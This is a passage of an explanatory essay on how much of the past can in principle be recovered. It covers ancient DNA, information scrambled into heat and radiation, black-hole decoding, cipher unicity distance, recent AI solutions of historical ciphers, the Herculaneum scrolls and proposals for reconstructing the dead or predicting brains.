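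Cold slows decay, but molecules have also survived in warmer places than researchers expected. *Eighteen million years of diverse enamel proteomes* describes proteins up to 18 million years old from Kenya, but it reports fewer kinds of protein fragment in older fossils and warns against overinterpreting them. Killgrove (2026), in *Scientists show that DNA can last for up to 50,000 years*, reports that researchers in South Africa have recovered animal DNA up to 50,000 years old.

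Researchers have also found ancient DNA in unexpected places. *Scientists Recovered 22,000-Year-Old Human DNA From Cave Dirt* (Cassella, 2026) describes DNA from several people in a Spanish cave layer that contains no human remains. Another team found ancient human DNA on cave walls, including in a painted red dot (*In a first, scientists extract ancient human DNA from cave walls*, National Geographic, 2026). Fossil squirrel droppings from the Arctic have yielded DNA from mammoths, bison, horses and big cats (*Ancient squirrel poop from Arctic permafrost contains DNA from mammoths, bison, horses*, Georgiou, 2026).

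These finds recovered molecules that had survived all along, not information that had been lost. Earlier ideas of how far back geneticists could go partly reflected where they had looked and how good their methods were. A superintelligence might push the records back a good deal further. Dinosaur DNA would be much harder to recover, because the last dinosaurs other than birds died out about 66 million years ago, 33 times the age of the oldest confirmed DNA. Dinosaur proteins may be more realistic, and one of the researchers on the Kenyan fossils has not ruled them out, according to Marianas Variety's *Ancient proteins found in fossils up to 24 million years old*.

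### Whether enough traces survive

Philosophers of science disagree about how much of the past is recoverable. The optimists start from the philosopher David Lewis's claim that an event usually leaves many more effects than are needed to establish that it happened. *Differences in the methodology and justification of the field sciences*, a SERC teaching resource, explains how Carol Cleland (2002) built on this claim. A past event tends to have extensive and varied effects, while a present event is rarely the whole cause of a future one. Historical scientists can therefore look for a "smoking gun", a trace that clearly favours one explanation over its rivals. Cleland concluded that their methods are as good as those of experimental scientists.

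Derek Turner replied in *Local Underdetermination in Historical Science* (2005) that even if an event has left more than enough traces, scientists may be unable to tell which of two explanations is true, because they cannot find the traces or cannot read them. He argued that this happens more often in historical science than in experimental science. An experimenter who cannot decide between two hypotheses can often design another test, but historical scientists cannot rerun an event such as the extinction of the dinosaurs to observe it with better instruments.

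Currie (2017), in *Hot blooded gluttons*, points out that scientists use connections between past events as evidence, in addition to direct traces. For example, a well-established fact about a glacier can support a conclusion about the landscape around it even where direct traces are few. An agent that understood more of these connections could reconstruct more of the past from the same evidence.

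Cleland's optimism about reconstructing the past suits large events best. The asteroid that struck at the end of the dinosaurs' age left a crater and a thin layer of iridium in rocks around the world, so evidence of it survives at thousands of sites. Turner's pessimism suits small events, such as what one dinosaur ate on a given morning, whose few traces may all have decayed long ago. Neither philosopher shows how many questions about the past are of each kind.

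Lewis's claim is also weaker than it sounds, because it can be true even if no one can reach the traces. When the clerk tossed the coin 100 times, each toss slightly disturbed the air and warmed the table. Collisions between molecules soon spread those effects through the room, and any light that escaped through the window is now far from Earth.

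## Information that is scrambled or has left the Earth

Suppose someone burns the only copy of a letter. Since different states of an isolated system always stay different, two different letters must leave different smoke, ash, heat and light. Laplace's intellect could therefore read the letter from its remains. In *The ultimate physical limits of privacy*, Aaronson thinks nobody can rule out that a civilisation in the very far future could do this too, but no technology we know of or can seriously imagine would be enough.

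To recover text from burned paper, the agent could measure the remains and calculate backwards instead of turning the smoke back into paper, as one of Aaronson's readers pointed out. Aaronson replied that detectors good enough for this would in practice amount to complete control of the region. He also thinks that an agent with only part of the final state would often learn nothing about the text, however much computing power it had.

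### How much of a scrambled message is enough

Scrambling spreads information over so many parts that no small portion reveals it. Aaronson considers N unknown bits about the past that have mixed thoroughly. Each bit an agent learns about the present halves the number of possible pasts, but the agent learns almost nothing about any particular past bit until only a few possibilities remain. It therefore needs almost N bits about the present to learn the one past bit it wants.

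A random invertible linear map can scramble 100 unknown bits into 100 output bits. Each output records whether a particular set of the original bits, usually about 50 of them, contains an odd or even number of 1s. Anyone who has all the outputs and knows the map can solve for the original bits.

An agent with only 90 outputs has cut the number of possible originals from 2¹⁰⁰ to 1,024. But to find the first original bit, it must combine some of its outputs so that all the other original bits cancel. It can form 2⁹⁰ − 1 combinations, each of which gives the parity of a different set of original bits, and there are 2¹⁰⁰ − 1 such sets. The chance that one of its combinations isolates the first bit is therefore

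(2⁹⁰ − 1) / (2¹⁰⁰ − 1) ≈ 1/1,024

If none does, exactly half of the 1,024 remaining possibilities have a 1 as the first bit, so the agent knows no more about that bit than it did at the start. The chance that one does rises to 1 in 32 with 95 outputs and to 1 in 2 with 99.

Background knowledge makes scrambled information much easier to reconstruct. If the agent already knows 80 of the 100 original bits, any 30 output bits will almost certainly give it the other 20. *Black holes as mirrors* (Hayden and Preskill, 2007) shows that, for a typical way of mixing the bits, k + c output bits are enough to recover k unknown bits, with a chance of failure of at most 2⁻ᶜ.

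According to Bennett (2009), in *Quantum Information, the Ambiguity of the Past*, an agent trying to recover d bits that have mixed with g other unknown bits needs more than g + d outputs of the mixing, and with fewer than g it learns nothing about them. A handwritten page of 2,000 characters contains at most about 10,000 bits, while the microstate of a litre of air contains 8 × 10²³. If the page burned and its text mixed thoroughly with one litre of air, an agent that knew only the air's temperature and pressure beforehand could measure 99.9 per cent of the final microstate and still know nothing about the text.

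Real fires mix things less thoroughly. A charred sheet that stays in one piece may still have legible ink, which the agent can read without measuring any air. The threshold applies to information that has gone into the smoke and heat.

### The threshold for qubits

In the quantum case the agent may need only about half of the system. Page (1993), in *Average Entropy of a Subsystem*, calculated how much information one part of a large system contains by itself, if the whole is in a random pure state. Let m be the number of basic states of the smaller part and n the number for the rest. When both are large, the answer is

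I ≈ m/(2n)

in units of about 1.44 bits. In a system of 100 qubits, 40 qubits contain less than a millionth of a bit on average. Sixty contain about 20 bits, and each further qubit adds two more. Most of the information is in correlations between the parts, so an agent that examines the parts separately will miss it.

Hayden and Preskill calculated that to recover k particular qubits from n that have been scrambled together, an agent needs slightly more than (n + k)/2 of the scrambled qubits. To recover ten out of 100, for example, it needs a few more than 55. It can collect these before deciding which ten it wants, but it cannot then recover another ten as well.

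These figures assume that everything else in the mixture started in a known state. By Bennett's rule, if g of the other qubits started in an unknown state, the agent needs more than (n + g + k)/2 qubits. This approaches the whole system when nearly all the other qubits started in an unknown state. The warm air around a burning letter starts almost entirely in an unknown state, so quantum mechanics does not lower the threshold for the letter to half the system.

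The thresholds also depend on how the mixing works. *Free fermionic black holes as polarised mirrors* studies a 2026 model in which the particles do not interact. Information thrown into this system comes out slowly, some kinds much more slowly than others.

### Bennett's estimate of what leaves the Earth

Much of the heat from a burning letter eventually leaves the Earth as infrared radiation. Bennett estimates that each square metre of the Earth's surface sends about 10³⁰ bits into space every year, while the rock beneath it captures only about 10²² in a form that lasts.

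His figure for radiation can be checked from his assumption of 300 watts per square metre at 300 kelvin. Dividing the power by the temperature gives an entropy of one joule per kelvin per square metre each second, or about 10²³ bits. Over a year that comes to 3 × 10³⁰ bits, or about 4 × 10³⁰ after allowing for the extra entropy of thermal radiation.

Bennett assumes a crust ten kilometres thick that stores one bit per cubic nanometre and lasts 100 million years. A column of crust one metre square contains 10³¹ cubic nanometres, so it captures 10²³ bits a year, ten times the figure he gives. Even at this higher rate, the radiation carries away at least 30 million times as much information as the rock can keep. Bennett estimated that all the digital data people saved in a year came to about 10²¹ bits, or two million per square metre of the Earth's surface.

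Most microscopic details of the past therefore cannot have a lasting record on Earth. But larger facts take up so little space that the comparison does not show which of them are lost. Bennett calculates that a video of the Earth's surface, with a frame every millisecond and detail down to a millimetre, would need about 10¹⁶ bits per square metre per year. The rock has room for millions of such videos. He concludes that new rock probably doesn't already contain one in scrambled form, because it holds only a small share of the outputs of the mixing, and a small share reveals almost nothing.

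This argument does not apply to ordinary records, because they form without much scrambling. Bennett shows a 1965 photograph of raindrop craters in a dry river bed in Las Vegas. Rain washed the craters away a few days later, and without the photograph, their positions would probably have left no trace on Earth. By contrast, the gold rings that Venetians dropped into their lagoon at an annual ceremony should still be there, although nobody knows where.

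Bennett is less sure about Jimmy Hoffa, the American union leader who disappeared in 1975. If the killers burned the body, dissolved the ashes, poured them into the sea and told nobody, the evidence may have left the Earth. The heat inside the planet has about a million times as much entropy as the Earth radiates in a year, so Bennett asks whether a cremation deep underground might leave evidence in that heat for half a million years. He thinks it would not, because an agent would first have to know the state of the heat already there, and most of the information that could have revealed that state has also radiated away.

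### Could anyone catch the radiation?

Heat from a letter burned in 1926 is now about 100 light-years away. In a vacuum, nothing sent after it today could catch up. Interstellar gas slows light very slightly, so a fast enough spacecraft could in principle overtake the radiation, but Bennett thinks the accelerating expansion of the universe probably rules this out. Galaxies more than roughly 16 billion light-years away will never receive light that leaves the Earth now, and radiation that gets far enough will be permanently out of our reach.

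Aaronson suggests surrounding the Earth with perfect mirrors before the letter burns. Bennett objects that the mirrors would reflect enough heat to badly overheat the planet. If the mirrors returned half of the outgoing heat while sunlight still came in, the average surface temperature would rise from 15°C to about 70°C. If they returned 90 per cent, it would reach about 240°C.

Storing the radiation in space would avoid the overheating, but the whole Earth emits more than 10⁴⁵ bits a year. At one bit per atom, storing a year's radiation would take at least 3 × 10¹⁹ kilograms of carbon, or about 1/2,000 of the Moon's mass. A collector built now also could not recover a letter burned last year.

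Natural reflections return far too little of the Earth's thermal radiation to recover the information in it. The Moon intercepts only about five millionths of that radiation, and most of what it intercepts never comes back. A faint reflection of an old television broadcast could be enough to recover the programme, though, because even a small part of the signal contains it. Bennett calls such reflections "extraterrestrial fossils".

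Alternatively, civilisations elsewhere might have been recording the radiation and might send us the results. To recover a thoroughly scrambled letter, they would need to have covered most of the sky around the Earth and started recording before anyone asked them to. They would have a better chance if the letter had once lain open outdoors on a clear day, because they would need only a small share of the sunlight it reflected. Even so, to distinguish pen strokes a millimetre wide from 100 light-years away, they would need a telescope, or a linked group of telescopes, nearly 4,000 times as wide as the distance from the Earth to the Sun.

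### How facts become public

Sunlight reflected from an open letter is the opposite of a scrambled message, because many separate parts of the light each reveal the text. Quantum Darwinism, a theory developed by the physicist Wojciech Zurek and others, uses this kind of redundancy to explain why people can agree about facts in a quantum world. A fact becomes classical when the surroundings contain many copies of it, so different observers can learn it independently without disturbing the object.

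In the simplest model, one qubit interacts in turn with four others that all start as |0⟩:

(a|0⟩ + b|1⟩)|0000⟩ → a|00000⟩ + b|11111⟩

Anyone who measures one of the four qubits learns whether the first qubit is 0 or 1, and they all get the same answer. None of them can find a and b from their own qubit. This does not violate the no-cloning theorem, because only the answer to whether the first qubit is 0 or 1 has been copied.

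Riedel and Zurek (2010), in *Quantum Darwinism in an Everyday Environment*, calculated how fast light makes such copies. They imagined a small sphere in a superposition of two nearby positions. Light from one direction destroys the superposition in a typical time τ, and after a much longer time t, the number of copies is about

R = (t/τ) / ln(1/(2δ ln 2))

where δ is the fraction of the information that each copy may lack. If each copy must contain 90 per cent of the information, the light makes a new one about every 2τ. A grain of dust one micrometre across, after a microsecond in sunlight, has its position recorded about 100 million times.

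Light that is equally bright from every direction would make no such copies, because its photons already travel in completely random directions, which cannot store anything new. Bennett gives the example of a pottery kiln, where the pots are hard to see by the kiln's own glow but clearly visible when a lamp shines in from outside.

*Redundancy of einselected information in quantum Darwinism* (2017) shows that adding irrelevant bits to an object's surroundings makes little difference to the number of useful copies of information about it there. But having many copies does not mean that anyone can read them. In *Redundant Records of the Past*, Strasberg (2026) points out that the copies may change very quickly even if the object stays the same. He also argues that the usual models need unusually simple interactions and describe only an object's present state, whereas a dinosaur fossil is a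 record of something that no longer exists. His examples show that many records of the same past event can form in a wider range of systems.

### Is a fact without a trace still a fact?

Bennett imagines a raindrop that quantum chance sends to one of two places, left or right. While the drop or its crater exists, light keeps copying its position, and everyone who looks agrees on where it fell. On the many-worlds view, the complete state still contains both outcomes:

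(|LLLL…⟩ + |RRRR…⟩)/√2

Each L or R stands for one copy. Once the crater is gone and the last copy has left the Earth, nothing on Earth is correlated with either outcome. Bennett quotes the physicist John Wheeler, "The past exists only insofar as it is recorded in the present," and concludes that people on Earth then have little reason to think that one outcome happened and the other did not.

Others think the drop fell in one place and we no longer know where. Bennett notes that one form of the Copenhagen interpretation implies this. He also reports that the physicist Rüdiger Schack would rather attribute reality to the lost poems of Sappho than to the wave function of the universe. Bennett leans the other way but calls it "only a matter of taste".

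He compares the raindrop's position, once information about it has escaped into space, to the path of a particle in an interferometer, a device that sends a particle along two routes at once and then recombines them. If nothing records the route, the two possibilities interfere, and it is wrong to say that the particle took only one. But a comment on Aaronson's post quotes the physicists Časlav Brukner and Anton Zeilinger, who hold that information about the route prevents interference even if it has spread through the whole universe. The two cases therefore differ physically, because information about the raindrop's position still exists in space.

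As with other quantum outcomes, the choice of view does not change the odds. An agent on Earth would give each side a probability of one half. If a reflection did bring back a copy, the copy would match any record people once made.

### Black holes

Throwing the letter into a black hole would hide it even better than burning it. Black holes slowly evaporate by giving off Hawking radiation. Stephen Hawking argued in 1976 that this process destroys information, but *Algebraic Complexity and Black Hole Complementarity* (2026) reports a general consensus that someone with enough of the radiation could in principle recover the information after the "Page time", when the hole has lost about half its initial entropy.

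Before that time, the radiation reveals almost nothing. But Hayden and Preskill show that if an agent has collected all the radiation from an old black hole and someone then throws in k qubits, the agent needs only slightly more than k further qubits of radiation to recover them. They therefore compare an old black hole to a mirror. Their result assumes that the hole mixes information very quickly and that the agent knows exactly how it does so.

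Decoding a black hole's radiation may be impossible in practice, even with enough radiation. In *Quantum Computation vs. Firewalls*, Harlow and Hayden (2013) conjecture that the decoding time grows exponentially with the entropy of the remaining hole. They also prove that a fast method that worked for every possible kind of mixing would solve a class of problems that most computer scientists believe are too hard even for quantum computers. *The Complexity of Quantum States and Transformations* (2016) estimates that a black hole with the mass of the Sun would evaporate in about 10⁶⁷ years, while decoding its radiation would take about 2 to the power of 10⁶⁷ years.

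Cochran and Mantri (2026), in *Black Hole Radiation Decoding in the Haar Random Oracle Model*, proved an exponential limit for a simplified case. Their agent can run the mixing process forwards or backwards any number of times but cannot see how it works. If h qubits remain in the hole, and h is at most a sixteenth of the total, recovering even one qubit from the radiation takes a number of runs proportional to 2ʰ. If 300 of 5,000 qubits remain in the hole, that is on the order of 10⁹⁰ runs. An agent that also had those 300 could recover everything by running the process backwards once.

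The same could be true of a burned letter. An agent might collect enough of the remains to determine the text and still be unable to work it out, because a small part was missing. Waddell and Xu (2026) proved a similar limit for a related problem in *Black holes as black boxes*, but they stress that such proofs do not apply if the agent knows how the mixing works and can exploit its structure. Some kinds of quantum mixing are easy to undo, as is the linear map in the example of the 100 bits.

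*Rescuing Complementarity With Little Drama* (2016) describes an argument by Jonathan Oppenheim and William Unruh that an agent might also do the hard part of the calculation before the black hole forms. *Black-Hole Radiation Decoding is Quantum Cryptography* (2022) proves that the radiation can be hard to decode only if certain kinds of quantum cryptography are secure. A superintelligence that found a general way to break them would also remove the computational barrier, but it would still have to collect the radiation.

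## Recovering lost texts and reconstructing people

An encrypted letter is a simpler problem than a burned one, because all its marks survive in the right order and anyone with the key can read it. An agent without the key can work out the message only if few possible messages fit the marks.

### How much text a codebreaker needs

In a simple substitution cipher, each letter of the alphabet always stands for the same letter. There are 26! possible keys, so an agent that knows the type of cipher but not the key lacks log₂(26!), or about 88.4, bits of information.

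The predictability of language can supply those bits. A letter picked at random from the alphabet carries 4.7 bits, but a letter in English text carries only about 1.2, because the letters around it make it easier to guess. Cryptographers call the other 3.5 bits redundancy. Most wrong keys decrypt a message into gibberish, and each extra letter of the message cuts the number of wrong keys that still produce sensible English by a factor of about 11.

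In 1949 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, worked out how long a message must be before only one sensible reading is likely to remain. This length, the unicity distance, is

U = H(K) / R

where H(K) is the entropy of the key and R is the redundancy per letter. Shapiro, in *A Brief Guide to the Authentication of Cryptanalytic Claims*, takes R as 3.53 bits and gets about 25 letters for simple substitution. A lower estimate of 3.2 bits gives about 28. A false solution is still quite likely at exactly this length, but the risk soon disappears. At 40 letters, the expected number of wrong keys that give sensible English is about 10⁻¹⁶.

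A codebreaker who uses only the frequencies of three-letter groups needs about 63 letters. An agent that also uses grammar and meaning can manage with fewer, so better reasoning helps with messages of 30 or 40 letters. It can't help much with a ten-letter message. If no letter in the message repeats, every sensible ten-letter phrase without a repeated letter fits it equally well.

The more we know about how a message was enciphered, the shorter it can be and still be deciphered reliably. Shapiro describes an eight-letter note, probably from 1597, in the margin of an early edition of Edmund Spenser's *The Faerie Queene*. Moving each letter 12 places along the 24-letter alphabet of the time gives "LO: LESTER", or Lord Leicester. Eight letters would be far too few to solve a general substitution cipher, but there are only 24 possible shifts, and Shapiro puts the chance that one of them would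 give a suitable phrase by accident at about 1 in 458,000.

### The one-time pad

A one-time pad is a random key as long as the message, which the sender uses only once. Each letter of the key sets how far to shift one letter of the message. Suppose an agent intercepts QXZBLM. The key QEGBJC turns it into ATTACK, and the key ZTGTUI turns it into RETIRE. Both keys were equally likely, and every other six-letter message also has a key that produces it.

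A longer message doesn't make a one-time pad easier to break, because each new letter adds 4.7 bits of unknown key and only 3.5 bits of redundancy. The intercepted text contains no information about the message beyond its length, so no agent can break the cipher by studying the text, even with unlimited computing power. It could still steal the key or guess the message from other evidence.

The proof requires a truly random key that is used only once. If the sender repeats a random 16-letter key, the unicity distance is about 21 letters. If the key is a memorable 16-letter English phrase, Shapiro estimates it has only 18.7 bits of entropy, which reduces the distance to about five letters. American codebreakers read some Soviet messages from the 1940s because the Soviets had issued the same pads twice.

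Most modern encryption uses short keys and relies on a computational limit instead. A 256-bit key has a unicity distance of about 73 letters of English, so a longer message normally has only one sensible reading, but that reading is hard to find.

### Historical ciphers solved with AI

Many unsolved old ciphers contained enough text to be solved, but nobody had done the work. The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026) reports that Carter Church, an engineer with little knowledge of codebreaking, used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to read an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals. The model took six hours to decipher two dozen lines of symbols, numbers and letters, which described the positions of French and allied troops. Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, said in October that people had used AI to crack most of the list since mid-September.

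Church said that AI mostly brings "persistence", and a cipher solved in August shows how much that can achieve. *Claude Fable 5.1 Solves the Cyphral Distich* (Jaff, 2026) describes the cipher, a set of 64 numbers by the 17th-century Scottish writer Thomas Urquhart. Earlier codebreakers had looked for a table that turned numbers into letters. Claude noticed that the cipher had two lines of 32 numbers and came after a set of 32 numbered petitions in the same book. Each number picks out a word in the matching petition, and the first letters of those words spell a rhyming prayer for King Charles II.

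The solution took 44 minutes, and the result is easy to check. Sixty-four letters of English contain about 226 bits of redundancy, and the rule leaves the solver very few choices. A wrong rule would therefore have almost no chance of producing a rhyming couplet that also fits Urquhart's politics.

Tomokiyo expects some of the remaining ciphers to stay unsolved for years because there is too little relevant data. For those, searching the archives may achieve more than further analysis. Cryptiana's *Reconstruction of a Cipher used by Charles de Danzay* (2026) describes a coded paragraph from 1574 by a French ambassador to Denmark, which may have been too short to solve by analysis. Sergey Ryabov reconstructed the cipher after finding a 1578 letter from the ambassador with the solution written in the margin.

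### Reading the Herculaneum scrolls

The eruption of Vesuvius in AD 79 turned hundreds of papyrus scrolls at Herculaneum into charcoal. Opening them destroys them, so researchers scan them with X-rays, trace the rolled-up sheet inside the scan, flatten it on a computer and use machine learning to detect faint ink.

In June 2026 the project published the first reading of a whole sealed scroll. According to Vesuvius Challenge's *An entire Herculaneum scroll has been read for the first time* (2026), it contains about 22 columns of a work on ethics, probably by a Stoic philosopher. The reading covers only what survives of the scroll. Earlier attempts to open it by hand had destroyed the outer layers, and the remaining core is about 8 centimetres high, out of an original 19 to 24. More than half of each column is therefore gone, and better scans of the core can't restore the missing text, though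 another copy of the book could.

A program that has learned the shapes of Greek letters might detect letters that aren't there. The researchers tested this with a different scroll, part of which they had read in 2023. A sharper scan later made the ink directly visible in the X-ray data, and the ink matched the earlier reading letter for letter.

In fainter passages, several readings can seem reasonable before such a check. *Writing seen in PHerc. 306B, for the first time in 2000 years* (Henderson and Nicolardi, 2026) describes a scrap of text on which several teams had found the same eight letters. For almost a month the experts couldn't agree on what came next, which looked like either a Greek *mu* or *nu*. A slightly clearer image then revealed a stroke that pointed to *alpha* and *iota* instead. With those letters, the passage probably says "that which is in itself desirable", a phrase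 with parallels in Aristotle and other philosophers.

### Recovering a text or inventing one

When nothing is left of a word, a reader can only estimate which words would fit. Aeneas, an AI model from Google DeepMind, does this for damaged Roman inscriptions. According to Google DeepMind (2025), the right answer was among Aeneas's 20 best guesses 73 per cent of the time for gaps of up to ten characters, or 58 per cent when it wasn't given the length of the gap.

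Accuracy depends heavily on what is missing. The Debrief reports a test by the writer Jason Colavito in which Aeneas correctly filled in common words but was far off on names and numbers. A few surviving letters may be enough to restore a stock phrase on a gravestone, but the dead person's age is much less predictable. A better model would draw on more formulas and more information about Roman names, but if the stone has lost the age and no other record gives it, the model can at best list possible ages with probabilities.

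Urquhart wrote a second, longer cipher, and Claude deciphered all of it except nine letters, which came out as CONERTHTO. A language model could easily suggest nine letters that fit the line's sense and metre, but they would be the model's own verse unless they also followed from the cipher's numbers.

Searching a text with loose rules can make an invented pattern look like a discovery. Shapiro describes how the literary scholar R. H. Winnick found every letter of the name WRIOTHESLEY twice in each of three lines of Shakespeare's sonnets and took this as a hidden reference to the Earl of Southampton. But the sonnets have more than 2,100 lines, and Winnick found such lines about as often in sonnets by other poets, so the letters are not evidence that Shakespeare hid the name there. An agent with more imagination could find more of these patterns, so it would need stricter tests to avoid fooling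 itself.

### Proposals for reconstructing the dead

Several writers have suggested that future computers could bring back the dead by reconstructing their minds. Their schemes differ mainly in how they deal with lost information.

"Quantum archaeology" relies on the idea that physics never destroys information, so an agent could calculate backwards from the present to a dead person's brain. The agent would need nearly all the matter and radiation the information has spread into, and much of that radiation has left the Earth. In a looser sense, the term means gathering every surviving trace and checking each against the others. This is ordinary historical research on a very large scale, and it can't recover more than the traces contain.

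In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec imagined an immense simulator that models the Earth's surface atom by atom and runs time forward and backward. It makes random choices at key points, producing many plausible histories. The physicist Frank Tipler proposed a method that needs no evidence about the dead. Turchin and Chernyakov's *Classification of Technological Approaches to the Revival of the Dead* summarises it as a superintelligence at the end of the universe that simulates every possible human. Tipler's plan required the universe to collapse and supply unlimited energy, but astronomers have since found that the universe's expansion is accelerating.

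Even with enough energy, Tipler's method would not reveal who had lived. A list of all 2¹⁰⁰ possible sequences of 100 coin tosses contains the sequence the clerk threw, but someone with the list knows no more about that sequence than someone without it.

Turchin gives the most detailed plan in *You Only Live Twice*. An AI would collect DNA, writings, videos and buried objects, then simulate human history and adjust the simulation until it matched the known facts. For example, the simulated Homer would have to write the *Iliad*. Turchin argues that simulating everyone together makes better use of the evidence than simulating one person at a time. If a town had a tower, for instance, everyone who lived there knew about it. But he accepts that some facts are lost, such as whether Tsar Alexander I took part in the plot to kill his father.

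To fill such gaps, Turchin adapts a thought experiment by Paul Almond. A technician who has lost the file of someone's brain scan fills a new file with random bits from a quantum device. If the many-worlds view is correct, every possible file appears in some branch, including the right one. Turchin assumes a mind takes up 10¹⁵ bytes, so the right file appears in about one in 2^(8 × 10¹⁵) branches. Most of the other files are gibberish or damaged minds.

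Turchin would improve the odds by starting from a general model of a human mind and adding what the AI knows about the person, so that the random device chooses only the unknown details. Agents in different branches would all do this, each expecting the others to do the same, and together they would recreate everyone. In *Forever for All* (2000), the writer Mike Perry makes a related argument that if the evidence fits several pasts, a person reconstructed partly by guesswork may match someone who lived in one of them.

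A mind built from the evidence and random bits can't reveal more about the person who died than the evidence does. This follows from the data-processing inequality, because the random bits are independent of that person. Turchin gives the example of Bob, who wants his friend John Smith back but remembers only that the surname began with S. Bob might be happy with any John whose surname starts with S, but the original John would not be happy with that substitute.

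Whether a match in another branch would count as survival depends on whether the many-worlds view is correct and on what makes someone the same person. Physics may help answer the first question, but it doesn't settle the second.

Random details also tend not to fit together. One critic quoted by Turchin points out that memories, skills and character come from a real life, so choosing them independently would usually produce a person who could never have lived. Simulating whole lives would avoid this, but it would take far more computing and would recreate the suffering in those lives, though Turchin suggests skipping the worst moments.

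### What a life leaves behind

Estimates of the information in a human mind vary enormously. In 1986 the psychologist Thomas Landauer used memory tests to estimate that an adult remembers about 10⁹ bits, or 125 megabytes. Estimates of what the brain could physically store are much higher. In 2015 Bartol and colleagues measured synapses, the connections between nerve cells, in a rat's brain and concluded that each could store about 4.7 bits in its size. A human brain has at least 10¹⁴ synapses, which at that rate could hold about 5 × 10¹⁴ bits.

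The table compares these figures with some of the traces a person might leave. It counts English text at 1.17 bits per letter.

| Item | Approximate bits |
| --- | --- |
| An entry of 100 letters in a parish register | 120 |
| The differences between one person's DNA and a standard genome | 3 × 10⁷ |
| 2,000 words of writing a day for 60 years | 3 × 10⁸ |
| What an adult remembers, by Landauer's estimate | 10⁹ |
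| The sizes of 10¹⁴ synapses | 5 × 10¹⁴ |
| A mind, as Turchin assumes | 8 × 10¹⁵ |

Even a very productive writer leaves text containing less than a third of the information in the lowest estimate for a mind, and about one part in two million of what the synapses might hold. Most people in history left no writing at all. Recording someone on video for 16 hours a day over 60 years, at a gigabyte an hour, would produce far more data, about 3 × 10¹⁵ bits. But most of those bits would describe walls, furniture and other people's faces, and reveal little about what the person thought.

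The comparison also exaggerates the loss in one respect. An agent could learn much of what a person knew, such as their language and the layout of their town, from other sources. Many details of a synapse may make no difference to anything the person would say or do. Nobody knows how many bits remain after removing both, so the table can't show how good the best possible reconstruction would be. It does suggest that the reconstruction would lack private memories that never affected anything outside the brain.

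### Information-theoretic death and preserved brains

Doctors' definitions of death have changed as they have learned to revive people after longer periods without a heartbeat. In 1992 the computer scientist Ralph Merkle proposed a definition, information-theoretic death, that wouldn't depend on the medicine available at the time. It occurs when the brain has lost so much of the information about a personality that no future technology could recover it from the remains.

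For a cremated brain, that point has passed. A preserved brain's parts are still close to where they were in life, so an agent could examine the tissue directly, without having to reverse the scattering of material through the air or catch radiation in space. If the connections between nerve cells survive, much of what they stored may survive too.

Cryonics organisations cool bodies or heads to about −196°C, where chemical decay almost stops. According to Turchin and Chernyakov, tissue could last for millions of years at that temperature. The damage happens before the tissue gets that cold, as brain cells start to break down soon after blood stops flowing and ice crystals tear their membranes. To prevent ice, technicians replace much of the water with chemicals that harden like glass, but those chemicals can be toxic. Turchin and Chernyakov therefore think that simply thawing and reviving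 a body is less likely to be possible than people once hoped. A future agent might use the brain as a source of data instead.

Toxicity matters less for that purpose, because a dead cell can still show where it was connected. In 2018 the Brain Preservation Foundation awarded a prize for a method that preserved a whole pig's brain so well that its synapses were visible under an electron microscope. The method uses a chemical fixative that kills the tissue, and it works best when it starts almost at the moment of death. Scientists don't yet know whether such a brain keeps every detail that memory depends on, or how much survives in people preserved hours after they died. Better instruments could make it possible to answer these questions from a preserved brain.

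### Could a scan predict a living person?

A living brain contains far more evidence about a person than the letters a dead person leaves behind. An agent that could scan the brain in enough detail might simulate it to find out what the person would do next.

Aaronson has explored whether quantum mechanics could prevent this. The no-cloning theorem stops anyone from copying an unknown quantum state, but his argument needs more than that, because an agent could, for example, measure a laser and work out reliable probabilities for the photons it emits. He therefore considers "freebits", qubits from the early universe that haven't passed through anything an agent could have measured, so that nobody could assign probabilities to their behavior.

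If such a photon hits someone's brain, it might slightly move a few molecules near a sodium channel, one of the gates that help determine whether a nerve cell fires. That cell could set off others, and this might eventually change a decision the person makes. To predict that decision, an agent would have to know the photon's state, which it couldn't learn without disturbing the photon.

Aaronson presents this as a possibility and raises several problems with it himself. The best candidates are photons that hot gas released about 380,000 years after the Big Bang, but that gas might count as a measurable source. The photons also couldn't reach someone deep in a mine, who would presumably become more predictable. And if a photon also affected things outside the brain, an agent could learn about the photon's state from those effects.

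A commenter Aaronson cites thought it was excessive to invoke quantum mechanics, because brains are hard to predict for many ordinary reasons. Aaronson replied that future technology, such as swarms of scanning robots, could overcome ordinary obstacles, whereas a law of physics would limit any technology. That is a fair reply for anyone seeking an absolute limit, but Aaronson also thinks the brain almost certainly computes and stores information classically. If so, an agent might be able to predict most of what someone does without copying any quantum states. The molecules in a brain rearrange completely during a night's sleep, yet the person wakes up still knowing their name and language and with the same habits.

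### Chaos in the brain

AI Impacts makes a similar argument from chaos. It reports that the Lyapunov time for chaotic activity in nerve cells is usually less than a second. It concludes that even the best physically possible copy of a brain would stop matching the original's chaotic activity within about a second.

Under the horizon formula, how long a copy stays accurate depends on its initial error. If that error is a millionth of the largest acceptable error, the copy stays accurate for about 14 Lyapunov times, or up to 14 seconds. Reducing the initial error another million-fold would add at most 14 seconds, so long forecasts of individual nerve signals would still fail.

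People's behaviour is often much more predictable than their nerve signals. AI Impacts accepts that some behaviour may not depend on the chaotic parts of the brain, and that chaotic activity can have stable averages. It also suggests that people predict each other fairly well because their brains work in similar ways, and that the rules of thumb they use might work better than a detailed simulation, just as long-term averages predict the weather better than detailed forecasts do far enough ahead.

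The argument is strongest for choices that are nearly balanced. Someone who can't decide between two cafés may choose because of a tiny fluctuation, while someone allergic to nuts will refuse peanuts every time. Neuroscientists don't know how many important decisions are nearly balanced. They also don't know whether the random behaviour of sodium channels ultimately comes from quantum effects or ordinary heat.

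Simulating a brain faces obstacles besides chaos. Biologists have known since 1986 how the 302 nerve cells of the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* connect, but as of 2023 nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the worm. AI Impacts attributes this partly to a lack of funding. A wiring diagram also leaves out how strong each connection is and how it changes, but better measurements could supply that information.

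### How well language models imitate particular people

Language models can already predict some of what people will say without a brain scan. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park and colleagues (2024) interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each, gave a model the transcripts, and had it answer a long survey of social attitudes as each person would. The model matched about 69 per cent of the participants' answers. When the participants retook the survey two weeks later, they matched about 81 per cent of their own earlier answers.

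Park and colleagues divide the first figure by the second and report an accuracy of 85 per cent. A model given only each person's age, sex, race and politics scored 71 per cent on the same scale, so a two-hour interview added 14 points.

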